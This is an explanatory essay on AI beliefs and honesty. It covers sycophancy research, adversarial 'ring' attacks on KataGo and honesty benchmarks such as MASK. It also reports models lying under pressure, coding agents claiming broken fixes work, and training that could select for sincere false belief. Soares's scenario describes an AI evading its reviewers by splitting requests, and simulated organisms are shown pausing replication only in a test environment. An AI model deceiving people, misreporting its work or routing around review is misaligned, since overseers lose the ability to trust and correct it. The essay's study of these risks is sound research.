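Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's false claims, including ones it would otherwise reject. The usual explanation is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so preference training teaches models to agree. If this explanation is complete, a sycophantic model gives a false answer while still representing the truth.

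Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the model instead treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight. Some deference is rational. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.9, and a user who is right 70% of the time prefers the other. By Bayes' rule, the model should lower its probability to

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79.

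The model should become less sure but keep its answer. To switch, it would have to assume that the user is right more than 90% of the time.

The researchers gave four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

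The most direct test of the approval view varied who would see the answer. In one version the user would see it and could respond, and in the other only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both. Separate checks showed that the models understood who would see their answers.

This makes it unlikely that the models agreed because they expected approval on that occasion. But preference training could still have caused the agreement. If it rewards agreement often enough, a model may learn to give users' claims too much weight even when no user is watching. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

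Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use a similar comparison to measure sycophancy. They measure how much a model's stated probability shifts when an unnamed person holds an opinion, then count any additional shift when the user holds it as sycophancy. They found this extra shift in forecasts about conversations and in moral and cultural judgments. They say that stated probabilities needn't match anything inside the model.

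Shapira and colleagues did look inside two smaller models, where they set to zero the 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also became less willing to accept correct information from credible sources. When the researchers selected parameters using only claims from such sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same parameters but not all.

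The practical drawback also appears in larger models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In half of those cases, the suggestion was right and the model's first answer was wrong.

### Proving whatever the user asks

In mathematics, a false claim can be hard to recognise. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) altered 501 competition problems so that the statement to be proved was plausible but false. GPT-5 tried to prove the false statement 29% of the time, the lowest rate among the 11 models tested.

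To check whether a model does this because it believes the statement, Petrov and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, to prove the opposite of each statement. It tried to do so in 97.7% of cases and misunderstood the problem in the rest. They conclude that the user's request, not the model's own view, determines what it tries to prove.

The check does rule out that the model firmly believed the false statements before the request, but it doesn't show that the model knew they were false. The model may have had no view, or it may have taken each request as evidence that the statement was provable, which is usually a safe assumption about a mathematics problem. Attempting a proof is also weaker evidence of belief than asserting something, since students will try to prove an assigned statement whether or not they believe it.

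Other results suggest that ignorance is a large part of why models go along with false claims. GPT-5 went along with the false version of a proof problem 21% of the time when it could solve the original, compared with 47% when it couldn't. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that models rarely give in when a claim is easy to check. On hard puzzles, two models stopped giving in entirely when they were allowed to reason as much as possible.

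Petrov and colleagues also made it look as if the model itself had proposed the false theorem. This made most models more likely to try to prove it, by up to 15.6 percentage points, even though they weren't deferring to a user's opinion. Trust in what the conversation already contains explains this more easily than seeking approval does.

A model's own reasoning can also lead it to agree with a user's wrong answer. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) tested four small reasoning models on questions they could usually answer, with a user suggesting a wrong answer after a personal conversation. In one case, a user whose grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami suggested "tidal waves" where the right answer was earthquakes and volcanoes. The model favoured the right answer until it wrote a sentence about the tsunami, then switched to the user's.

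To find out when agreement arises, Duszenko fitted probes to the models' activations at the end of the prompt and at each of the 30 words or word fragments before a sentence that committed the model to the wrong answer. The results indicated that agreement built up during the reasoning rather than being settled by the prompt. A model may have come to believe something false for the length of one session. But Duszenko trained the probes to recognise sentences that lead to agreement, not what the model takes to be true, so they could also have detected a model working toward the answer it intended to report.

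### Different kinds of agreement

If sycophantic answers are sincere, a model should represent them much as it represents ordinary true statements. To test this, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, had a model answer questions alone, then again after a user with impressive qualifications gave a different answer. Ordinary truth probes compared answers in which the model had given in with answers in which it had kept its original view, and ranked them correctly only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

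The probes hardly registered the changed answers as false, which fits sincere agreement. But a probe fitted to such answers could pick them out almost perfectly, and Ying and colleagues conclude that models represent when they are being sycophantic. That probe may only detect that the model has abandoned its earlier answer, though, which would also happen in an honest change of mind.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions in models' activations for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and flattering praise, and could strengthen or weaken each one independently, according to a summary in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026). This separation would be surprising if sycophantic agreement were only genuine agreement based on too little evidence.

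How closely giving in to users on facts resembles giving in on matters of opinion may differ between models. Baez and colleagues found that in Gemma-3-12B, a probe fitted to one worked nearly as well on the other, but in Llama-3.1-8B it worked much less well. Shapira and colleagues likewise found no consistent link between agreement on facts and either flattery about a user's work or excessive validation of a user's moral views. Giving the user's view too much weight as evidence could plausibly explain why a model agrees on hard factual questions, but it doesn't explain well why a model praises bad poetry, since the model can read the poem for itself.

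### Whether preference training reaches beliefs

Training changes a model's beliefs most reliably when it presents a plausible falsehood as fact in many different contexts. Harmful training on a narrow subject can also change beliefs, at least partly, by making false claims more credible to the model without stating them. When a model can satisfy its training by playing a role, the training usually changes only what the model says it believes.

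Ordinary preference training has features of both. It rewards individual answers, which a model can change without changing its beliefs, but it does so across many contexts. Du and colleagues found stability in facts about cities, but raters seldom reward errors about such facts, so the finding doesn't settle whether preference training changes what a model believes.

Sycophancy provides better evidence that post-training has an effect. Ying and colleagues fitted probes to several kinds of ordinary truth, then tested the probes on sycophantic answers. The probes ranked pairs of answers correctly 74% of the time in the pretrained version of Llama 70B, but only 62% of the time in the post-trained version. Something in post-training had made the model's internal representations of sycophantic falsehoods less like those of ordinary ones. The comparison can't separate the effect of preference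 training from that of the other stages, or show whether the model had come to believe the falsehoods.

Character training also provides some evidence, because one of its stages teaches the model to prefer some answers to others. It shifted the probe readings more than twice as far as light fine-tuning did. But the preferred answers all expressed the same worldview, and the later training on self-descriptions may have caused much of the shift.

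None of these studies measured belief depth before and after ordinary preference training on questions where raters consistently favour a falsehood. The experiments with synthetic documents suggest that a model would be most likely to adopt a falsehood that it already finds plausible, that conflicts with little else it knows, and that comes up in many contexts. For a coding agent, "My fix works" meets all three conditions. If raters reward that claim across thousands of tasks without checking it, training is more likely to change the agent's belief about its own work than its belief about gravity.

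## Whether a superintelligence would make predictable errors

A developer who knows that an agent overrates its bug fixes can trust its reports less. This works only if people can predict the agent's errors. Yudkowsky expects that people couldn't tell in advance which way a superintelligence (an AI system far better than humans at every intellectual task) would be wrong. He doesn't claim that such a system would always be right.

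### Epistemic efficiency

Yudkowsky calls an agent epistemically efficient if an observer can't predict directional biases in its estimates. According to *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, an agent has this property relative to a particular observer and within a particular domain.

Suppose the coding agent estimates how long programs will take to run. It could be efficient relative to a developer even if its estimates were often wrong by half, as long as she couldn't tell which were too high and which too low. If she notices that its estimates for database programs are usually 20% too low, it is no longer efficient relative to her in that domain, even if her own unaided guesses would be far worse. It is still efficient relative to a colleague who hasn't noticed the pattern.

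Arbital's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence needn't know the exact number, but if people had good reason to expect its estimate to be 10% too high, it could follow the same reasoning and lower the estimate.

This idea is modeled on the prices of heavily traded shares. If investors could tell that a $100 share would be worth $110 in a month, they would buy it now and push its price close to $110. Prices can still be badly wrong, but people can't reliably tell whether they are too high or too low.

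Anyone who spots a mispriced share can profit by correcting its price, but other errors can persist for years after people notice them. Arbital points out that a company's shares often rise as soon as it fires its chief executive, because many investors already knew that keeping the executive was a mistake but couldn't make money by correcting it. A trained model is more like the company than the share price, because someone may know about its error without having any way to remove it.

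Probability theory shows when efficiency is guaranteed. Let *X* be the unknown quantity, *A* the agent's evidence and *O* the observer's. Suppose the agent's estimate is the correct average given its evidence, E(*X* | *A*), and its evidence includes everything the observer knows. The error that the observer expects is then

E[ E(*X* | *A*) − *X* | *O* ] = E(*X* | *O*) − E(*X* | *O*) = 0.

This assumes that both started with the same probabilities and that the agent reasons correctly. It also fails if the observer has evidence the agent lacks. A developer who knows that a sensor reads two degrees too high can predict the error of an agent that trusts the sensor, however well the agent reasons.

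The agent must also be able to consider any explanation that people can. The instructor would fail this condition because she never considered that ordinary performances tend to follow extreme ones. Anyone who understood that pattern could predict that she would overrate criticism.

A model can be efficient relative to humans and still have distorted beliefs. If people share a false belief about the far future and a model learns it from their writing, none of them can predict the model's error, so the model is efficient relative to them on that subject.

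### A proof in two steps

A comment on the Arbital page offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. It has two premises:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
2. A superintelligence is, by definition, better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

Suppose a human could predict one of a superintelligence's errors. The superintelligence could predict the error too, by the second premise, and would already have corrected it, by the first. So a superintelligence makes no errors that a human could predict.

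The second premise comes close to assuming the conclusion. In 1966 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Predicting the machine's errors is an intellectual activity, so a machine whose errors people could predict would not fully meet the definition. Under this definition, the proof does not establish whether developers will ever build such a machine, or how powerful a system could become without being one.

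The premise also has to be stronger than the claim that the system is better than people on average. Suppose the system has 1,000 systematic errors and can detect 990 of them, while people can detect only 50. If two of those 50 are among the ten the system misses, people can still predict those two errors.

The first premise fails if a bias is useful. In the game of Chicken, the driver who visibly believed that a crash was worth 2 earned more than she would have with accurate beliefs. An agent can't easily keep believing something it knows to be false, but if it suspected it had such a bias, it would have a reason not to investigate. It would then never learn of the bias, so the first premise wouldn't apply.

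Correcting a bias can also take more effort than it is worth, just as trying the slot machine's second arm wasn't worthwhile when few pulls remained. The agent would then leave the bias alone, and a person who had already noticed it could keep predicting the resulting errors.

Some systems can't correct themselves. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse competence with the ability to learn. Someone whose brain damage prevented them from forming new long-term memories could still be a brilliant scientist. AI developers routinely separate the two, since each released version of a system can be fixed software that works without learning. Such a system could keep repeating an error even after all its users knew about it.

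A fixed model may still adjust its answers if its instructions describe its past mistakes. Drexler also notes that developers can combine the experience of many copies and release an improved version. But the correction then depends on whether the developers notice the error and think it worth fixing, rather than on the system's intelligence.

### Whether the threshold matters

Christiano objects that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency. He interprets efficiency as roughly being smarter than people in every way, whereas most discussions concern systems that are smarter in some ways. He thinks that crossing this threshold changes how hard it is for humans to do anything useful, but doesn't fundamentally change the safety problem or a system's economic value. He also thinks that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier, and is willing to assume,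 as a first step, that a system is efficient relative to an average college graduate.

A reply on the same page defends the concept of efficiency as a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will believe something for a reason humans can see is bad. It concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs.

Christiano seems right about danger, since a system with obvious blind spots could still do great harm. The efficiency threshold matters more for oversight, because someone has good grounds to correct a system's estimate only if the system is inefficient relative to that person. Once it is efficient relative to everyone, people could no longer improve on its honest estimates, though they could still catch it lying.

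### The dispute over overconfidence

In a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Tim Hua argued that the first AI systems able to transform society might be overconfident and so build dangerous technology that they wrongly believed to be safe. Much of the discussion that followed was about whether a system that capable could be so predictably wrong.

One commenter, JG, thought a superintelligence was very unlikely to make predictable errors. JG argued that a dangerous agent would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and could correct it with almost no effort, just by lowering its confidence.

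The arithmetic supports JG when the error is large and general. Suppose an agent says it is 90% sure of answers that are right only 70% of the time. It would typically get 14 out of 20 right, whereas an agent whose 90% was accurate would get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. After seeing these results, the agent could lower its stated confidence to 70%. A gap of two percentage points would take about a thousand cases to detect.

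Another commenter, FS, replied that an agent might notice its overconfidence and still be unable to fix it without weakening its other abilities. FS agreed that an agent could correct itself on any one class of questions, such as how likely a patient with chest pain is to have a certain blood test result, by collecting past cases, measuring its errors and building a correction. But FS expected the first dangerous agents to remain inefficient where results are hard to obtain, where people notice a subcategory that the agent misses, and where the agent never thought the effort worthwhile.

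The simple correction can fail if the agent misses a subcategory. Suppose the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time overall, but 95% of the time for common diseases and 45% for rare ones, with equal numbers of each. Lowering its stated confidence to 70% makes the agent calibrated on average, but a doctor who knows the difference can still predict that this figure will be 25 points too low for common diseases and 25 points too high for rare ones.

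JG accepted that poor predictions are plausible where data is scarce, and denied only that a capable agent would be overconfident in every domain. FS gave perhaps a 30% chance that the first dangerous systems would be much worse than humans at learning from mistakes. The remaining disagreement was therefore partly about how soon AI systems will learn efficiently from experience.

Hua replied that developers don't always make even easy corrections, and that a model could be well calibrated on tasks that are easy to check but overconfident on others. He was extrapolating from current language models. JG said that these mostly can't keep learning as they work, and that adding this ability makes the extrapolation much less reasonable. If JG is right, general overconfidence should fade once systems can learn from their own records. The errors that FS listed could last longer, because they arise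 where the agent has few such records or doesn't study them.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Go programs have played far better than any human since the 2010s. They learn mainly through self-play, which means learning from the results of games against themselves.

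For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, its estimated chance of winning is still high many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

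The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions before each move, and it could still win when KataGo examined ten million. The attacker is otherwise weak and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Arbital cites superhuman game-playing as a precedent for efficiency, on the grounds that a modern chess program will make no mistake that an ordinary person could recognise. The same claim was false of Go programs. KataGo overestimated its chance of winning whenever its stones formed a ring, and an amateur who knew about the attack that exploited this could predict the error.

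*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program. The first was KataGo's own. Since December 2022, it had started a small share of its training games from examples of the attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program then learned to resist it. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the network type was the cause. The table shows results when the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move.

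| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used versions of the same ring attack. People find the versions about equally easy to defend against, but the programs didn't reliably apply what they learned from one version to the next. After nine rounds, the program could beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker won 81% of its games using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. That attack worked when the program examined 512 positions per move, but won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096. Examining more positions can therefore remove some predictable errors, but not all.

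Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays itself may never meet an opponent that builds these positions, so nothing corrects its misjudgment of them. This is what the feedback view predicts. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Zhou and Riis's related argument that programs trained this way can become champions without becoming true experts. But lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the defended programs had plenty of feedback on ring attacks and still lost to new versions of them.

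The 2024 tests appear to be the latest published tests of defences against newly trained attackers. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites as known weaknesses KataGo's vulnerability to the attacks and another program's mishandling of ladders, a pattern beginners learn. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, so training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work.

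### Easy questions that leading models get wrong

Go programs only play Go, so their blind spots might not be good evidence about general systems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

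The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and these models' average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

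A model can score lower for consistency without making predictable errors. If it is right 97% of the time and its mistakes occur at random, it will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. But the errors are concentrated in visual perception, which lets people predict where a model is likely to be wrong. If the model is as confident about pictures as about text, people can also predict that it will be overconfident about pictures. The exam doesn't measure confidence, so it doesn't show whether the models are less confident about pictures.

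The questions are also a biased sample. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong at least once in four tries, so the results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

Different models can share the same weaknesses. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark based on published experiments on human cognition, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to do well and badly on the same experiments. Their judgments were also systematically more confident and less varied than people's. However, the benchmark compares models with people rather than with the truth, so some of this difference could be human error.

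### What this implies for much stronger systems

KataGo shows that a system can be far better than any human in a domain and still make errors there that amateurs can predict. Great skill in a domain is therefore not enough to establish efficiency there. Kelly and colleagues similarly contrast models' failures on easy questions with AI's formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow.

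None of these systems is a superintelligence in Good's sense, so they aren't counterexamples to the proof. KataGo can't read a description of the ring attack or reflect on why it lost, whereas a language model can read about its errors and reflect on them. If it knew it miscounts objects in pictures, it could enlarge the picture, use another program or express less confidence. A much stronger system should compensate for its weaknesses more reliably, if it finds out about them.

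Once researchers publish a list of failures, developers can train against it, and both the feedback view and the convergence view predict improvement on those questions. The two views differ about failures that nobody has published. If new models also stopped making errors that their developers had never looked for, that would be evidence that greater capability removes predictable errors in general. In Go, training against known attacks didn't have this general effect.

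People can also use programs to find a system's errors. A program much weaker at Go than KataGo found the ring attack, with the advantage that it could query KataGo's network without limit and train against a copy that didn't change. Similar tools might let people predict the errors of a system much more capable than they are. A system could therefore become efficient relative to unaided humans well before it became efficient relative to humans using such tools.

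## Honest systems with false beliefs

If developers trained a system so that it never said anything it didn't believe, it wouldn't lie, but its answers would still be only as accurate as its beliefs.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties. For any statement *S*, a system is

- honest if it states *S* only when it believes *S*,
- undeluded if it believes *S* only when *S* is true, and
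- truthful if it states *S* only when *S* is true.

A system that is honest and has accurate beliefs must be truthful, but honesty alone doesn't guarantee that what a system says is true. Any system that makes many statements will sometimes be wrong, so Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, but they think complete honesty may be possible.

### True and false beliefs, sincere and insincere reports

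A system's belief can be true or false, and its report can match the belief or contradict it.

| | Says what it believes | Says what it doesn't believe |
|---|---|---|
| **True belief** | A coding agent sees that two tests failed and says so. | The agent sees the failures and says that all tests passed. |
| **False belief** | The agent misreads the output and says that all tests passed. | A shop assistant misreads its list, concludes that a vacuum cleaner has no HEPA filter, and tells the customer it has one. It does. |

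The shop assistant's statement is true but dishonest. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* (2026) also points out that a statement can be both. Someone who checked only the facts would find nothing wrong, even though the assistant would probably have said the same about a vacuum cleaner with no filter.

An agent that misreads its test output and reports "all tests passed" makes a sincere misreport, a false statement that matches its own false belief. A test of honesty compares the statement with the belief, so the agent passes the honesty test. Better lie detection wouldn't help, because even a perfect truth probe would show that the agent believes its statement. To find the error, someone has to check the statement against the world, for instance by rerunning the tests.

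Claude Mythos 5.2 may sincerely misreport how novel a piece of research is. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model is very good at reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. If it believes its own assessments, only someone who knows the literature would catch the mistake.

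### Measuring honesty and accuracy separately

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers give the model a reason to misstate the fact. Separately, they ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, with two further questions if the answer is yes or no. If the model's answers to these questions are consistent, the researchers treat them as its belief.

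Another language model then extracts the claim from each answer. A program counts the tested model as lying if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and as inaccurate if its belief differs from the known answer. A model that had correct beliefs about 80 out of 100 facts and always said what it believed would score 100% for honesty and 80% for accuracy, despite making 20 false statements.

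Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest. Computing power had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The accuracy result supports the convergence view, at least for facts that people have already checked. The honesty result shows that a model with more accurate beliefs isn't necessarily more honest about them.

Honesty scores have since risen for some models. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of examples and Grok 2 in 63%. Anthropic's April 2026 summary of results, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, scores range from about 42% to 96%. In the 2026 replication, most of the seven newer models tested still fit the old pattern, but two were much more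 honest than their computing power would predict and were also among the most accurate.

Honesty can also fall from one model to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the claim fairly harmless. Yet it scored higher for accuracy on factual questions than every other Claude model except Mythos 5.

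Honesty scores count evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief as not lying. Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25% to 35% of responses, so a model with a score of 96% may state its belief plainly only 61% to 71% of the time. In a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, its creators said they also calculate a score without the "no belief" cases, but weren't sure it was fair to compare models on different sets of examples.

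The test can also mistake a sincere error for a lie. In 27% of the leaderboard's examples, the instructions contain the relevant fact, and the researchers assume that the model believes it. A model that misread those instructions would count as lying. So would a model whose belief changed under pressure during one conversation, because the researchers measure its belief in a separate conversation. To reduce this risk, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that offered new evidence. They also found that models often admitted afterwards that they had lied.

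### How penalties for lying could select for false belief

Evans and colleagues warn that honesty training can lead to what they call strategic delusion. If developers penalise lies but still reward a false statement, a system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the statement.

Suppose raters give a coding agent 1 for saying a bug is fixed and 0.6 for admitting it isn't. Believing a broken fix works lowers the agent's score by 0.1 through bad decisions elsewhere. Developers then add a lie detector that catches half of all lies, and subtract 2 for each lie it catches.

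| What the agent does when its fix has failed | Reward without the detector | Reward with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Knows and admits it | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Knows and lies | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Believes the fix works and says so | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without the detector, the agent does best by lying, so it has no incentive to give up its accurate belief. Once the detector is added, the agent does best by holding the false belief. Honest admission would be best only if the false belief lost the agent more than 0.4 elsewhere. This is Trivers's theory of self-deception, with the developers as the people being deceived, and it explains why a better lie detector could make the problem worse.

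However, training changes a model in small steps rather than picking the best of all the options, so the model may find another way to avoid the penalty first. It might evade the question, mislead people with literally true statements, or represent its beliefs in a form that the detector can't read. Evans and colleagues mention that a penalty for dishonesty could produce systems that are hard to interpret.

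Their argument is theoretical, but experiments support parts of it. Preference training can reward false claims, as it did in the simulated shop. Training on synthetic documents can make a model treat a plausible falsehood much like real knowledge. The models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained to bluff still distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones. This is what one would expect from their argument, because nothing penalised the models for lying. None of these experiments both rewarded a falsehood and penalised the model for disbelieving it, then measured whether the belief changed. It is therefore still a conjecture that training would select for sincere error under these conditions.

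### Misleading people without representing deception

A system can also mislead people without lying or believing anything false. Nate Soares of MIRI calls a version of this problem "deep deceptiveness". He imagines an AI that sends experiments to a laboratory and has been trained to drop any thought of getting around human reviewers. Long, unfamiliar instructions cause delays because people read them before approving them. The AI can't think about the reviewers directly, but it can study the delays as an ordinary obstacle. It converts the problem into an abstract network, searches for the best route, and finds that it should send a dozen small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday.

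The AI has found a way around its reviewers, although no step in its reasoning was about deceiving anyone. Each step used a method it needs for ordinary work, so developers couldn't train those methods away without making it much less capable. Soares argues that the trouble arises because avoiding review really does help the AI reach its goal, and a good general problem-solver tends to find and use such facts.

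*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes a real example involving much simpler systems. The computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment and deleting it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment and start again afterwards, which misled Ofria even though they had no thoughts about him.

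Ofria's organisms show that selection can produce misleading behaviour without any representation of deceit. They don't show that a reasoning system trained to be honest would behave like the AI in Soares's story, which he considers unlikely in its details. If one did, comparing its words with its beliefs would reveal no mismatch. Checking its statements might not help either, since every instruction it sent to the laboratory could be accurate. Someone would have to notice that the reviewers were no longer reading the long requests. According to *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, Ofria finally succeeded in a similar way, by watching for the specific behaviour he wanted to prevent and stopping it when it began.

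### Giving models false beliefs on purpose

Developers can have good reasons to implant a false belief. If a model thinks a simulated company is real, developers can see how it behaves when it expects real consequences. Researchers taught copies of o3 opposite things about what its grader rewards, and learned something they couldn't have learned by asking the model. A false belief could also act as a safeguard. For example, a model that wrongly believes a dangerous chemical procedure doesn't work can't explain the procedure to someone who tricks it into trying.

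The same technique would let a company deceive its customers through an honest model. A developer could make a sales assistant believe that a product is safer than it is, and the assistant would pass any honesty test. Evans and colleagues point out that a developer could choose beliefs that mislead users as much as possible while hardly affecting the system's own work, and could perhaps switch them on only when needed. In discussing a different problem, networks of AI systems with no clear boundaries, they imagine a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something other staff know to be false. They suggest we might say the company had lied, even if the spokesperson hadn't. The same could be said of a company that gave its sales assistant a false belief.

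Another objection is that lying to models during tests gives them reason to distrust their developers. Suppose 30% of a model's sessions are tests, and developers tell it in every session that the situation is real. A model that knows about this policy learns nothing from the statement and should still think there is a 30% chance of a test. If developers never made the statement falsely, the model could rely on it. Developers may badly want that trust in an emergency, such as when they need a model to believe that an order to stop is genuine.

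Safeguards based on false beliefs may also be fragile. In Soares's story, the AI eventually notices that its thoughts keep failing on one topic and starts to investigate. A model that is good at chemistry might notice that the procedure it believes is useless should work. If it did, developers would lose both the safeguard and some of the model's trust.

These objections are weaker for research copies that never deal with the public. Evans and colleagues say that studying untruthful systems may carry little risk if the systems interact only with their own developers. This reasoning applies to most tests, but not to false beliefs in a released product. Even in research, a model may later be trained on text about the experiments and become less likely to accept what developers tell it.

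### Rewarding accuracy, calibration and outside checks

The most direct remedy for sincere error is to stop rewarding falsehoods. If raters in the earlier example ran the tests and gave 0 for a false claim that the bug was fixed, honestly admitting that it wasn't would earn the most, with or without the lie detector. Evans and colleagues suggest training systems on carefully selected texts and on people's judgments of what is true. But the judges have to know the answer, which gets harder as systems learn more than people do. Evans and colleagues compare judges in that situation to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. They suggest giving the judges help from other AI systems, which works only if those systems don't share the same errors.

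Calibration training rewards a system for knowing how likely it is to be right. One common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. If the agent's fixes work with probability *p* and it states *q*, its average penalty is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. An agent whose fixes work 60% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.36 if it says 95%, and 0.24 if it says 60%. Sincerity makes no difference to the penalty, so this method puts pressure on sincere overconfidence as well as on boasting.

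The penalty has to apply to what the system tells people. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, describes a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly, a user who trusts it will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling proposes rewarding models for wording that matches their confidence and for saying "I don't know" when appropriate. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −3 and "I don't know" scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. But raters tend to prefer a confident attempt to "I don't know", which makes such a rule difficult to apply.

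Outside fact-checks don't depend on the developer's rewards. Evans and colleagues propose a standard against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard applies regardless of why a system made the statement, even if the system believed it. Certification bodies would test systems before and after release, and adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements. Strategic delusion would then be no defence wherever the facts are available. But adjudicators would have a lot of power, which Evans and colleagues worry governments or other interests could use for censorship or propaganda. They also worry that official errors could become hard to correct.

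Honesty tests remain useful where nobody can check the facts, since a capable system's sincere opinion may be the best evidence people have. Developers could avoid most of the pressure toward strategic delusion by using these tests only to assess finished models, not to train them. Some pressure would remain if developers kept discarding models that failed and releasing ones that passed.

### Whether honesty training is enough

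On the convergence view, honesty training should be nearly enough to make a very capable system's statements true, because its beliefs would be mostly accurate. A convenient false belief would damage too much of the system's other work to persist. On the feedback view, honesty training would be enough only where something also tests the system's beliefs. Elsewhere, an honest system would sincerely repeat the errors in its training text.

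If training can distort beliefs, honesty training could turn some lies into sincere errors. For example, a coding agent that falsely claims its fix works could come to believe the claim, especially if it never has to build on the fix afterwards.

Developers could test these predictions by scoring honesty and accuracy separately before and after honesty training, including on questions where raters favour a falsehood. Honesty should rise whether the training works as intended or causes strategic delusion, so developers who tracked only honesty would see the same improvement in both cases. If the training works as intended, accuracy should stay the same. If it causes strategic delusion, accuracy should fall on questions where raters favour a falsehood and hold steady on others.

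## Extracting what a model knows but does not say

Developers can score honesty and accuracy separately only on questions whose answers people can check. On other questions, a model may have more information than anyone who asks it. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally but does not include in its answers, and several research groups have tried to extract it.

### The diamond in the vault

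Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem by imagining an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos look best.

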